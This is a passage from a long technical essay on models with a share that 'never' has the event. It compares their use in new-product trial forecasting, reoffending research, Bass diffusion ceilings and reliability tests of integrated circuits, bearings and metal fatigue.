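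Adding a never share to the exponential-gamma makes almost no difference to these errors. When the error is averaged over all the remaining weeks instead of measured only in the last one, the never share reduces it in the test markets from 17% to 16% with 13 weeks of data and from 10% to 9% with 26. In the national launches, it raises the error from 27% to 29% with 13 weeks and leaves it at 9% with 26. With 19 products in one group and 12 in the other, differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The extra parameter seems useless for this purpose, but these averages are not evidence that it does harm.

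### How early a test market can stop

A test market costs money every week it runs, so a manufacturer wants to know how early it can stop. Hardie, Fader and Zeithammer (2003) studied this question in *Forecasting new product trial in a controlled test market environment* by varying the length of the test market. They also built a set of models to compare the contributions of different components, including the effects of marketing activity such as promotions.

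Hardie and colleagues say that capturing differences between households is critically important. Including marketing activity could also improve forecasts, especially with fewer than 20 weeks of data. Judging by Product R, this is probably because a model that includes promotion dates can attribute a burst of purchases to the promotions, rather than treating the quiet weeks afterwards as evidence that everyone who will ever buy has already bought.

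In their handbook chapter *Forecasting Trial Sales of New Consumer Packaged Goods Products*, Fader and Hardie (2001) condensed research on the subject into ten principles. They consider marketing effects and differences between households critical for an accurate and timely forecast. They describe both a never-buyer component and a complex model structure as often detrimental. They advise basing the length of the calibration period heavily on whether the model includes marketing effects.

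"Often detrimental" seems too strong for the exponential-gamma, because adding a never share to it raised the year-end error by at most one percentage point in the 1998 comparison. The stronger case against the never share is that a year of data can hardly determine it and that including it does not consistently improve forecasts. These are good reasons for a forecaster to leave it out, but they are not evidence that the true share is zero, since the data cannot distinguish zero from 50%. The chapter and both comparisons come from the same small group of researchers, so Wright and Stern's separate set of launches is a valuable check.

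### National launches and a simple multiplier

Shops take up a new product at more varied times in a national launch than in a test market, and a household cannot buy what its shop does not stock. In Wright and Stern's 12 launches, which include four drugs prescribed by British doctors, an average of 5% of the first-year buyers had bought by week 4, 15% by week 8, 25% by week 12 and 35% by week 16. After the first month, the cumulative share rises in a straight line. Because 13 weeks of such data show no slowdown, a curve fitted to them cannot estimate the share of never-buyers or the spread of buying rates. As expected, all three models had errors of around 30% at that point, which fell to around 10% with another 13 weeks of data.

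Wright and Stern therefore tried a method that doesn't model households. To estimate a new product's first-year buyers, they divided its count of buyers at a given week by the average fraction of first-year buyers that other products had gained by that week. In national launches the fraction was 0.31 at week 13, so managers can roughly triple the count, and 0.62 at week 26. In test markets, where purchases come sooner, the fractions at the same weeks were 0.60 and 0.78.

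For product B, these fractions give forecasts of 113 households from week 13 and 129 from week 26. These are closer to the actual 139 than the split exponential's forecasts, but not as close as the exponential-gamma's. For product C, the fractions give 287 and 240, which are further from the actual 213 than either model's forecasts.

Averaged over many products, the multiplier does well. In the 12 national launches, its year-end error was 13% with 13 weeks of data, less than half that of any of the models, and 6% with 26 weeks. Wright and Stern calculated each product's multiplier using only data from the other products.

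They then applied the unchanged multipliers to 34 further drug launches. The multipliers still forecast year-end sales slightly better than an exponential-gamma model fitted to each launch, but most of their advantage disappeared. Their error was 26%, compared with 28% for the exponential-gamma, with 13 weeks of data, and 13% compared with 15% with 26 weeks. The 43% reduction in error in Wright and Stern's abstract refers to the average over all the remaining weeks, not to the year-end forecast.

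A straight line through the early data did much worse. Its forecasts from week 13 had a year-end error of 41%, and it had a strong tendency to forecast too many buyers. First purchases clearly slow down during the year. A manager can use other products' records to estimate roughly how much they slow without knowing whether the remaining households are slow or will never buy, and that estimate is probably enough for deciding how much to produce.

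### Why criminologists reached a different verdict

Schmidt and Witte found that including a never share greatly improved their forecasts of returns to prison, while the marketing studies found little or no benefit once they had allowed for people buying at different rates. They compared the never share with different models, which helps explain why their results differ.

Adding a never share seems to improve a model much less when the model already has another way to represent differences between people. Schmidt and Witte's main comparison gave everyone in the cohort the same timing distribution. The marketing comparisons measured the improvement over an exponential-gamma model that already allowed for different rates. In criminology too, the improvement became much smaller when Chung and colleagues let recorded characteristics change how soon people returned.

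The federal rearrest figures allow a rough test of the marketers' exponential-gamma model on reoffending. For the 2005 cohort, the curve through the percentages arrested after one and three years has r = 0.82 and a = 0.98 years. It predicts that 85% would have a new arrest within nine years, and 83% did. For the 2008 cohort, the same method predicts 84% within ten years, and the actual figure was 82%.

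The exponential-gamma is therefore far better than the split exponential, which was about ten percentage points too low for both cohorts. It is nearly as good as the split lognormal, even though it has one fewer parameter and no separate group who never reoffend. A criminologist who had started with the exponential-gamma might have seen little need to add such a group.

The exponential-gamma model would not suit all reoffending data, because its hazard can only fall, whereas the hazard in Schmidt and Witte's cohort rose for some months before falling. If each person has a constant rate, no distribution of rates can reproduce that rise. The model has the same problem with new products whose retail distribution builds up slowly.

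The two fields also work over different periods. The marketing studies forecast the end of the first year from its first weeks or months, and over that period a household that buys once in fifty years is practically indistinguishable from a never-buyer. In the worked example, the split exponential and the exponential-gamma differ by three percentage points after two years and by more than 13 after ten. Criminologists have records long enough to show such differences. In the 18 years of records from Essex County, for example, a two-group model fitted the later years better than the alternative model. No comparable test exists for the grocery products because their records stop at week 52.

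The purpose of the model probably matters most. A manufacturer wants to know how many households will have tried the product by December, and can leave out p if the forecast is as good or better without it. A criminologist or a parole board often wants to know the share who will never return, which can't be estimated with a model that omits p. The exponential-gamma model, for example, sets that share to zero by assuming that everyone will eventually be arrested, however long it takes.

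A researcher could instead estimate the share who will have no event within a stated time, say 20 years. Both models define that share, and researchers can check it against a long enough record. The models may still give different estimates, as they do for the tenth year of product B, but the gap is smaller than for the share who will never have an event. The share for a stated time is also more useful for deciding whether an old conviction should still count against a job applicant, since a person who would take 190 years to reoffend poses the same risk as one who never will.

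## Why estimated market ceilings change as data accumulate

A household that buys a clothes dryer seldom needs another for years, so a manufacturer's early sales depend mostly on how many households will ever want one. A dryer company deciding how large a factory to build therefore has more reason than a grocery manufacturer to account for the share of households that will never buy. Marketing researchers call the number of eventual buyers the ceiling, which equals the number of households multiplied by the share that will eventually buy. They often estimate it from the first years of sales.

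### The Bass model

The standard model comes from Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*. It assumes that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, give a version for yearly data:

n(t) = [s + q · N(t−1)/M] · [M − N(t−1)]

Here n(t) is the number of new buyers in year t, N(t−1) is the total number of buyers at the end of the previous year, and M is the ceiling. The second bracket is the number of eventual buyers who have not yet bought, and the first is the fraction of them who buy in year t.

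The coefficient of innovation, s (p in marketing texts), is the fraction who would buy without influence from earlier buyers. A low s delays the growth of sales. The coefficient of imitation, q, determines how much the fraction who buy rises as more people own the product. If q is zero, the model reduces to Fourt and Woodlock's, in which sales fall from the start. If q is larger than s, sales usually rise to a peak and then fall.

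Lilien and colleagues give the example of a room temperature control unit with s = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a ceiling of 16 million. The formula gives sales of 1.6 million in the first year and a peak of about 2.5 million in the fourth. Bass reported that the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well for eleven consumer durables, but he applied it to historical data, whereas a manufacturer needs to estimate the ceiling before sales peak.

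### How far the estimate drifts

*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examined a pattern in published studies, where the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation. The estimated coefficient of imitation tended to fall as researchers added later data, and to be lower when the estimated ceiling was higher.

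The model was refitted to data on twelve real innovations, with later observations added each time. On average, a 10% increase in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%, lowered q by 10% and raised s by 15%. A reliable estimate of the ceiling would have hardly changed, while a fixed multiple of the latest total would have risen by 10%.

A wrong model could cause this drift, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from the Bass model itself. The estimates still drifted about as much as in the real series. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, the estimates of the ceiling and s could each be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high. The bias depended on how noisy the data were, how many observations there were and how much adoption was still to come.

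A 20% error in the estimated ceiling can cause a much larger error in the forecast of future sales. If 700,000 of an eventual million buyers have already bought, an estimated ceiling of 800,000 implies only 100,000 more sales instead of 300,000.

### Why early sales barely constrain the ceiling

Multiplying out the Bass equation shows where the ceiling enters:

n(t) = sM + (q − s) · N(t−1) − (q/M) · N(t−1)²

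The first term contains only the product sM, so raising the ceiling M and lowering s in proportion leaves it unchanged. The second does not contain M. Only the last term, which slows growth as the market fills, can separate the ceiling from the other parameters, and it is small while N is small.

The table shows sales in thousands under three ceilings, with s and q chosen so that the early years agree.

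| Ceiling | s | q | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.030 | 0.495 | 18 | 37 | 65 | 77 | 83 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 20 | 37 | 64 | 79 | 95 | 105 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0105 | 0.345 | 21 | 37 | 63 | 80 | 101 | 165 |

After six years, about 270,000 to 280,000 people have bought in each case, and the yearly figures never differ by more than about 3,000. Ordinary variation in sales would hide such differences. The higher ceilings also require a lower q, so the estimates of the ceiling and q move in opposite directions.

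Suppose the true ceiling is one million, but a recession cuts sales in year seven from 95,000 to 83,000. The record then looks much like the first row of the table, and a researcher would put the ceiling near 600,000. The model has no term for the economy, so it treats any slowdown as the market filling up.

*What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?*, a 2019 study of national solar markets, gives a formula that shows why the ceiling often lies near the latest total. If adoption spreads only by imitation, and r is the current growth rate of the total, then

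M = N · q/(q − r).

If q is 40% a year and there are a million owners, a current growth rate of 30% implies a ceiling of four million, 20% implies two million and 10% implies 1.3 million. The more growth has slowed, the closer the estimated ceiling is to the current total. In one market, the solar study estimated a ceiling of about 3 GW, which was very close to the last observation and half the minimum target.

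An estimated ceiling near the last total can be right, because most eventual buyers may have bought by then. The formula alone does not explain why estimates are too low on average. If the true growth rate is 30%, measuring it as 25% gives a ceiling of 2.7 million and measuring it as 35% gives eight million, so the ceiling's upward error is larger than its downward error. Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute the low estimates to data with too little information for the number of parameters estimated together. Researchers may also add to the bias by capping or discarding absurdly high estimates while accepting low ones that look reasonable.

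### How long a forecaster must wait

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, calculated how much data any unbiased method would need to estimate the ceiling, M. The number of adopters needed grows in proportion to M^(2/3). For a ceiling of one million, their formulas imply that about 14,000 people must adopt before the standard error is as small as the ceiling, and about 67,000 before it falls to 10% of the ceiling. These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the model is exactly right, the other two parameters are known and the researcher sees the time of every adoption.

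Although 14,000 adopters is a small part of a million, reaching that number takes a long time when adoption spreads by imitation. Starting from one adopter, the total must double about 14 times to reach 14,000, and only about five more times to reach the half million at which sales peak. Baek and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the ceiling until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed. The wait is shorter if many people buy without being influenced by others.

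Even data from well after the peak may not be enough for a stable estimate of the ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee (2001), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, refitted the Bass model to twelve series, adding one observation at a time. The table compares the first and last estimates for five of them.

| Innovation | Observations used | First estimate of eventual share | Last estimate |
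|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 11 to 18 half-years | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Clothes dryers | 25 to 29 years | 22.9% | 27.8% |
| Colour television | 12 to 17 years | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Ultrasound | 11 to 14 years | 100% | 80.1% |
| Air conditioners | 32 to 35 years | 28.6% | 22.5% |

Adoption of CT scanners peaked in the ninth half-year, but the estimated share that would eventually adopt kept rising with each added half-year of data from the eleventh to the eighteenth. The last estimate was higher than the first in seven of the twelve series and lower in the other five, so early estimates of the ceiling are not always too low.

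Bemmaor and Lee trace the direction of the drift to the shape of the sales curve. When imitation dominates, a Bass curve falls after its peak about as fast as it rose. If real sales fall more slowly, as they seem to have done for CT scanners, late buyers keep arriving after the fitted curve has levelled off, and the estimated ceiling rises. If real sales fall faster, it drops. (Bemmaor and Lee call the slow decline left skew, apparently because the peak leans left, but most statisticians would call it right skew.)

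The first people to adopt a technology may behave and influence one another differently from everyone else. *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a 2021 paper on S-shaped curves, argues that in that case early data contain no information about the final level of adoption, and fitting a simple curve gives only "spurious certainty".

### Are non-buyers a separate group?

For goods that people buy repeatedly, researchers can use household panels to estimate the share of households that will never buy. In a given year, 80% of households may not buy a particular brand. One explanation is that many of these are "hard-core" non-buyers who will never buy it, such as households without a cat in the case of cat food. Researchers in the tradition of Andrew Ehrenberg argue that most of the 80% are very light buyers who happened not to buy that year.

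Ehrenberg's *Repeat-Buying* (2000) holds that two numbers predict many aspects of buying: the share of households that buy a brand and how often those households buy it on average. The main model in this tradition, the negative binomial distribution (NBD), applies the exponential-gamma model's assumptions to the number of purchases instead of the time to the first one. Like the exponential-gamma, it therefore includes no share of households that will never buy.

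Longer panels support part of this reply. In *The unbearable lightness of buying*, Dawes, Graham and colleagues (2021) followed 200 British consumer-goods brands in a panel of households that reported continuously for five years. Brands with stable sales had more than twice as many buyers over five years as in one year, so a given year's count leaves out more than half of them. Over the five years, 80% of a brand's buyers bought it once a year or less.

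Graham and Kennedy (2022), in *Quantifying the target market for advertisers*, found a similar pattern for 55 leading brands. The share of households that had bought a stable brand typically doubled when the observation period grew from one quarter to one year, and doubled again when it grew to five years. Over a third of the five-year buyers bought the brand only once.

These figures allow a rough test of the two explanations. Suppose 10% of households buy a brand in a quarter and 20% in a year. An NBD fitted to both figures with no never share predicts that 33% will buy within five years. If half of all households could never buy, the prediction falls to 31%. The typical doubling gives 40%, which is more than either version predicts. Some households probably change their habits over five years. If so, it is also doubtful whether those that bought nothing in the first year should be labelled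 "never" buyers.

However, the panels do not show that *most* first-year non-buyers are light buyers. In this example, 80 of every 100 households buy nothing in the first year, and only 20 of those 80 buy in the next four years. The other 60 could be hard-core non-buyers or households that buy even less often than those 20.

### Fixing the ceiling from outside

Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to set the market ceiling using a source other than sales data, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and to use sales only to estimate s and q. Early sales determine the ceiling less well than they determine the other two parameters.

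Baek and colleagues tested how much knowing the ceiling would improve forecasts, using American records of doctor visits for flu-like illness. In their epidemic model, the ceiling is the number of people who could become recorded cases. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the model's forecasts of peak size were within 50% of the actual size. That share rose to almost 90% when they fixed the ceiling at the value estimated from the whole season. Forecasters don't have that value in advance, so this result is an upper limit on how much outside information about the ceiling could help.

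A wrong ceiling taken from outside the sales data can also go unnoticed, because early sales fit a wide range of ceilings equally well. The solar study fixed the ceiling slightly above the minimum target, which made the recent slowdown look like a strong negative shock that later sales would have to make up for. If the target was unrealistic, the slowdown may instead have been the market nearing saturation.

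Dass, Moradi and Zihagh (2022), in *Forecasting purchase rates of new products introduced in existing categories*, used households' purchases of other brands in the same category as a different kind of outside information. A household that has bought juice ten times without trying the new brand is stronger evidence that some households never will than one that hasn't bought any juice. They report that these purchases predicted the share who would ever try a product better than elapsed time did, though in only four cases, two of them involving established brands.

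### Borrowing from earlier products

Before a launch there are no sales to fit, so a forecaster can take s and q from similar products, but the forecast depends heavily on which products they choose. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, a guide to this method, illustrates the Bass curve with s between 0.005 and 0.03 and q between 0.2 and 0.4. Sales peak in about year 6 with the highest values of both and in about year 18 with the lowest.

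Lilien and colleagues warn that the available examples are mostly successful products, because little is known about the sales of failed ones. Forecasts based on these examples will be too high unless the forecaster allows for the chance of failure. Wright and Stern's multipliers improved on fitted models, but they forecast the number of first-year buyers and do not estimate a market ceiling.

Better evidence for borrowing a ceiling comes from the first months of COVID-19. Baek and colleagues estimated ceilings for American regions where new infections had already peaked, then used regional characteristics to predict ceilings elsewhere. Forecasts made this way long before the target date of 21 May 2020 were much more accurate than forecasts fitted to each region alone. When the forecasts were made close to that date, the two methods were about equally accurate. The comparison covered only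 regions that had peaked by then, so it provides little evidence about places where the epidemic was still growing, and the ceilings applied only to that spring's outbreak.

### More flexible curves and repeated fitting

A curve of the wrong shape may cause the drift, so Van den Bulte and Lilien tried a more flexible curve on six innovations. The estimates drifted more, because the same few observations had to determine more parameters.

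Bemmaor and Lee's more flexible model forecast their real series slightly better than the Bass model one period ahead, with an average error of 4.65 compared with 5.05, but worse three periods ahead, with 7.51 compared with 6.43. But these averages combine series measured in different units, and the worse result at three periods depends on one of them, a 1943 series on the adoption of corn. Without it, the flexible model is also slightly ahead at three periods. Its forecasts may therefore be better than the averages suggest, even though its parameters are less stable.

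A researcher can plot the estimated ceiling against the length of the record, as with the rearrest data, but a short flat stretch is only weak evidence that the estimate has settled. For colour television, the estimated eventual share was 85.9% after 13 years and 86.4% after 14, but rose to 95.2% by year 17. A forecaster also cannot correct for the average drift by raising every estimate, because the estimates fell in five of Bemmaor and Lee's twelve series.

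## Life tests in which most units never fail

In Meeker's 1987 study of integrated circuits, the share that never fails has a physical basis, because only circuits with a hidden manufacturing defect are likely to fail during the test. There is no such physical basis for the share of households that never buy or released prisoners who never reoffend. Engineers can also keep the test conditions constant and examine the failed circuits. But they still have to decide how long to run the test, and if it is too short, they learn almost nothing about the defective proportion.

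Reliability engineers usually start by assuming that every item eventually fails, as NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* does. Meeker recalls in *Reliability data analysis* that many engineers long believed they had to make all units fail before they could analyse the data. That would have been hopeless for the 4,156 circuits in his study. Only 28 failed during 1,370 hours (about eight weeks) of testing at 80°C and 80% relative humidity.

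According to *Motivation for the study*, a summary of the problem, the manufacturer was shipping defective circuits and wanted to remove them by burn-in, which means running every circuit before sale so that the defective ones fail in the factory. Heat and humidity speed up burn-in, but the company worried that an accelerated test might not give meaningful information. It wanted to know the probability of failure before 100 hours, the hazard at 100 hours and the burn-in time that would remove most defective units. The engineers also hoped that future tests could be much shorter, perhaps 200 or 300 hours.

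### Fitting the defective proportion

The model combines an eventual share p, here the defective proportion, with a Weibull timing distribution:

F(t) = p · (1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)).

The scale η is the time by which 63% of the defective circuits have failed. Each defective circuit's hazard falls with time if the shape β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1.

The recorded times appear to be inspection times, so each circuit that failed did so somewhere between two inspections. It therefore contributes a factor of p[G(t₂) − G(t₁)] to the likelihood, where t₁ is the last inspection it passed and t₂ the first it failed. To illustrate the estimation, suppose that inspections at 1, 10, 100 and 1,370 hours found 6, 8, 11 and 3 new failures, which add up to the 28 in the real test.

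The maximum likelihood estimate of p is then 0.67%, which is 28 divided by 4,156, because the fitted curve implies that almost all the defective circuits failed during the test. The estimated shape is about 0.5, so the hazard falls even among defective circuits, probably because some defects are more severe than others.

Under this fit, about 0.6% of circuits fail before 100 hours, and the hazard at 100 hours is about eight failures per million circuits per hour. A burn-in of nine hours would remove half the defective circuits, 110 hours would remove 90%, and roughly 450 hours would remove 99%. These times apply to circuits tested under heat and humidity. A customer's circuits would take longer to fail, but the test alone isn't enough to estimate how much longer.

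### What the first 100 hours reveal

If the engineers had stopped after 100 hours, they would have seen 25 of the 28 failures and estimated the defective proportion at 0.73%, almost the same as after 1,370 hours. A manager might conclude that the last 1,270 hours were unnecessary.

The profile likelihood shows why they were not. To calculate it, a researcher fixes p at some value, finds the η and β that fit best with that p, and records the likelihood. Repeating this for many values of p shows how much worse the fit gets as p moves away from the best estimate. The likelihoods in the table are scaled so that the best fit for each test length has a value of 1.

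| Defective proportion | Relative likelihood after 100 hours | Relative likelihood after 1,370 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.67% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.81 | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.0008 |

After 100 hours, the data are only 1.4 times as probable under the best estimate of p, the share of circuits that will eventually fail, as under the assumption that all of them will. After 1,370 hours, this ratio is more than 1,200. An approximate 95% confidence interval for p, made up of every value with a relative likelihood of at least 0.15, runs from 0.45% to 0.96% for the full test, but from 0.43% to 100% for the first 100 hours.

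The first 25 failures give a lower bound on the defective proportion, p, but not an upper bound. Even if p is 100%, a Weibull distribution with a much smaller shape parameter can spread the remaining failures over a very long time and look almost the same in the first 100 hours.

The Wald interval, the symmetrical interval that Maltz avoided, would have hidden the problem. For the 100-hour data it runs from 0.05% to 1.4%, and both ends are misleading. If only 0.05% of circuits were defective, a sample of this size would contain two defective circuits on average, yet 25 had already failed. The upper end excludes 2% and 100%, which fit almost as well as the best estimate. JMP's *Statistical Methods in Reliability*, which accompanies a video by Meeker, advises using the likelihood interval when it differs greatly from the Wald interval. After 1,370 hours the Wald interval is 0.42% to 0.92%,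 close to the likelihood interval, so the choice no longer matters.

The defective proportion also matters to customers. The two explanations of the failures in the first 100 hours imply hazards of 10 and 17 failures per million circuits per hour at 100 hours. By 1,000 hours, the hazard is about 0.1 per million if only 0.73% of circuits are defective, and 3.4 per million if all of them will eventually fail. Burn-in would make the surviving circuits very reliable in the first case, but in the second they would continue to fail in use.

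### How long to test, and how many units

JMP advises testing long enough to decide whether many units are failing slowly or a small fraction are failing rapidly. A planner can estimate how long that is by calculating when the two explanations start to predict different numbers of failures. In the example, both fit the 25 failures in the first 100 hours. By 300 hours, there should be about four more failures if only a small group is defective, compared with nine if every circuit is susceptible. By 1,370 hours, there should be five more in the first case and 28 more in the second, again counting from hour 100.

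Finding exactly four more failures in a 300-hour test would be about seven times as probable under the first forecast as under the second. That would be useful evidence, but a manufacturer might want more before telling customers that over 99% of its circuits will never fail.

Testing more circuits can partly make up for a shorter test. If failures kept occurring in the same proportions, a 100-hour test would need about 18,000 circuits to reject p = 1 at the 5% level. It would need about 95,000 to provide as much evidence against p = 1 as the 1,370-hour test. Both figures assume that the Weibull is exactly right. A larger sample reduces random error, but if the true curve has a different shape, even a test of 95,000 circuits will give a precise but wrong estimate of what happens after 100 hours.

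Once a test is long enough for nearly all defective units to fail, the relative standard error of the estimated defective proportion is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures. With 28 failures it is 19%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 failures, or about 15,000 circuits if 0.67% are defective. If only half that share were defective, the test would need twice as many circuits.

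Chip makers test for early defects and wear-out separately. Johnson and Shirley (2013) list one experiment that runs about 10,000 units for 48 hours at high voltage and temperature to find hidden defects, and another that runs about 300 units for 500 hours to study wear-out. A sample of 300 would be too small to find a rare defect reliably. If 0.67% of units had the defect, the sample would contain two defective units on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none. Wear-out affects every unit, so a few hundred are enough to study it, but the test has to run longer.

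Another way to get enough failures is to deliberately make units that are more likely to be defective. *Defective Subpopulations* (Trindade, 2021) describes a type of semiconductor module in which a small fraction of units have moisture trapped inside the seal. Engineers tested 100 parts specially made to increase the chance of trapping moisture, and 15 failed within 2,000 hours. The earliest failure Trindade lists came at 597 hours, so a 500-hour test would probably have found no failures.

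Engineers can use this kind of test to estimate how quickly moisture makes a module fail, but not how many ordinary modules contain moisture, because the 15 failures came from a population with an artificially high defective proportion. They can reasonably apply the failure-time distribution to normal production if the trapped moisture is typical of moisture found there. The defective proportion, p, must be estimated from a sample of normal production. Knowing the failure-time distribution in advance makes that sample much more informative, because only p is left to estimate.

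### Failures reported by customers

Manufacturers often discover a defect only after selling the product. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes the usual situation, in which a few unexpected failures come in and the company needs to know what fraction of its products are susceptible and how fast those will fail. These are p and G(t) again, but the units have been in use for different lengths of time, most for only a short time.

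One of Meeker's examples is a bearing cage, the part that holds a bearing's balls or rollers in place. Of 1,703 cages in service, six had failed, and the oldest had run for 2,220 hours. The design specification allowed 10% to fail by 8,000 hours. Meeker fitted a Weibull distribution, assuming every cage would eventually fail, then refitted it with the shape parameter fixed at different values. The table shows what the fitted curves imply.

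| Weibull shape | Hours until 10% have failed | Share failing by 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6,500 | 14% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 34% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 96% |

The estimated shape was about 2, but with six failures its standard error is roughly a third of the estimate, so none of these shapes is implausible. The part misses its specification in every row, and the severity ranges from a moderate problem to the failure of nearly every cage.

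These forecasts also assume that every cage is susceptible. If the six failed cages came from a faulty batch that made up 1% of production, no more than 1% would ever fail from this cause, and the rest would easily meet the specification. Six failures are too few to tell whether the batch or the design is at fault. Meeker advises looking for outside information, from past experience or from knowledge of how the part fails. Cutting open the failed cages or tracing their serial numbers would probably settle the question sooner than waiting more months.

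In another case, involving 2,256 jet engine bleed systems, which draw compressed air from the engine, the outside information was location. The failures did not follow a single Weibull curve, so Meeker fitted one curve to the systems at one base and another to those everywhere else. He concludes that a change of slope on a Weibull plot often indicates a different cause of failure, and that analysts should look for characteristics that explain it. An analyst who fitted a split-population model to all the systems together might have labelled the failing group "defective", when the difference may have been where the systems were used.

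### A circuit without the defect still wears out

Circuits without a manufacturing defect can still fail later from corrosion or wear. A more complete model therefore gives every unit a wear-out time and gives a share p an additional, earlier cause of failure. Meeker and Escobar include a model of this kind among the case studies in *Statistical Methods for Reliability Data*.

If the two causes act independently, a unit is still working at time t only if it has escaped both. The share that has failed is

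F(t) = 1 − [1 − p · G(t)] · [1 − W(t)],

where G(t) is the timing distribution of defect failures and W(t) is the probability of wearing out by time t. G(t) applies to a share p of units and W(t) to all of them. If W(t) stays at zero throughout the test, the formula reduces to the ordinary split-population model. As t grows, W(t) approaches one and so does F(t), so no unit lasts forever.

Suppose that 2% of a product's units have a defect that makes them fail at a constant hazard rate of 2 per year, and that time to wear-out follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 4 and a scale of 10 years.

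| Year | Share failed by end of year | Share of working units that fail during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 3.6% |

After two years the curve is nearly flat at 2%, which is the true proportion of defective units. But 64% of all units will have failed by the end of year ten, so the flat curve does not show that the other 98% will never fail. The flat stretch separates early failures from later ones, which have different causes.

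The 2% estimate depends on the gap between early failures from defects and later wear-out. *Parameter Estimation of Limited Failure Population Model With a Weibull Underlying Distribution* (2020) describes the failure times of defective and non-defective units as having well-separated peaks. If wear-out began in the first year, the curve would never level off and the two kinds of failure would overlap. An engineer could then confuse a larger defective group with early wear-out.

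Recording the cause of each failure helps prevent this. A unit that fails from the defect at time t contributes p · g(t) · [1 − W(t)] to the likelihood, and one that wears out contributes w(t) · [1 − p · G(t)], where g and w are the densities of the two kinds of failure. If the cause is unknown, the unit contributes the sum of the two, and the failure time is the only evidence of the cause. In 2019, Mittman, Lewis-Beck and Meeker applied a combined model of this kind to field data on hard drives.

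One of Meeker's examples shows how much it can help to know the cause of each failure. Of 30 devices tracked in the field, 15 failed from electrical surges, seven wore out and eight were still working. A single Weibull fitted to all 22 failures has a shape of 0.93, which means a nearly constant hazard, so the curve gives no sign that some devices were wearing out. The company needed to know this because it wanted to improve the device, and surges and wear call for different fixes. The example doesn't require a share of devices that never fail, since a surge can presumably hit any device, but a single curve can mislead in the same way when the early failures come from a defective minority.

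Wear-out can also stay hidden for many years. In Meeker's data on missile rocket motors, about 2,000 firings produced three catastrophic failures, all in older missiles. Firing a missile destroys it, so each firing shows only whether the motor had already deteriorated by that age. The fitted Weibull, with a shape of 8.1 and a scale of 21 years, implies that 0.2% of motors have deteriorated by year 10, 6% by year 15, 46% by year 20 and 98% by year 25.

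That curve is based on only three failures, so the true figures could be quite different. But it fits the record, and a researcher who had seen only missiles under ten years old would have found almost no sign of a problem. The inventory held about 20,000 missiles, so it mattered a great deal whether they would never fail or would fail after fifteen years.

### When a test ends without any failures

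A test without failures gives the least information about the share of units that will never fail. If none of n units fails by time T, the likelihood is (1 − p · G(T))ⁿ, where p is the share of units with the defect and G(T) is the probability that a defective unit fails by T. The likelihood is highest when p · G(T) is zero, so the test can't distinguish between no unit having the defect and every unit having it but none failing by T. It only puts an upper limit on the share that fails by T, of about 3/n with 95% confidence.

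General Electric was in the second situation. According to Meeker, it designed a cheaper refrigerator compressor in the early 1980s and stopped accelerated testing after a year with no failures. More than a million were in service by 1987. The first failure came after a year and a half, and virtually all the compressors would eventually have failed prematurely. The company replaced every one it could find, at a total cost of more than $450 million.

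An accelerated test is supposed to fit many years of use into one, so the first year of testing should have covered the first eighteen months in a kitchen. Either the test did not speed up this kind of failure, or it differed from real use in some other way. AT&T had a similar experience with a new battery in 1972. Accelerated tests predicted a life of 70 years, and the company installed hundreds of thousands. Problems began in 1978, and a large proportion of the batteries needed replacing.

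The circuit test also assumes that heat and humidity provoke the failures that matter in ordinary use. They speed up only failures that depend on them, so a circuit that survives 1,370 hours of both may still have a weak joint that breaks after repeated cooling and warming. The model's 99.3% would be immune to the causes of failure that the test provoked, and an engineer needs to know those causes before promising anything about ordinary use. Meeker and Escobar devote a section to the pitfalls of accelerated life testing.

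### The fatigue limit

The problem is harder for metals because the share of parts that never fail depends on the load. A metal part that bends back and forth can crack under a load far too small to break it at once, which engineers call fatigue. The heavier the load, the fewer cycles the part survives. The fatigue limit is a load below which the part supposedly never breaks. In the split-population model, this means p is zero below the limit for a part with no other weakness.

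The evidence for fatigue limits came largely from specimens that were still intact when the experimenter stopped the test at about ten million cycles. At 100 cycles a second, ten million cycles take 28 hours, while ten billion would take more than three years, which helps explain why experimenters stopped when they did. But the surviving specimens are censored, and calling them unbreakable assumes that they would not have failed later.

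Fatigue tests in Meeker's slides show that survivors of a life test need not be a separate group that would never fail. Experimenters ran 72 alloy specimens for up to 300,000 cycles, and 67 broke. An ordinary lognormal model, which assumes that every specimen eventually breaks, fits the data with a median of about 169,000 cycles. It predicts that 3.9% of specimens, or about three of the 72, would last beyond 300,000 cycles. Five did, a difference that random variation could easily explain. The model also predicts that 99% would break by 361,000 cycles, so running the test a fifth longer could have shown whether the five survivors were unusual.

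The lives of specimens at different loads give some indication of whether a limit exists. The case studies in Meeker and Escobar's textbook include a regression model with a fatigue limit, in which life depends on the load. In a simple version, typical life grows without bound as the load s comes down to the limit γ:

life = C / (s − γ)^m.

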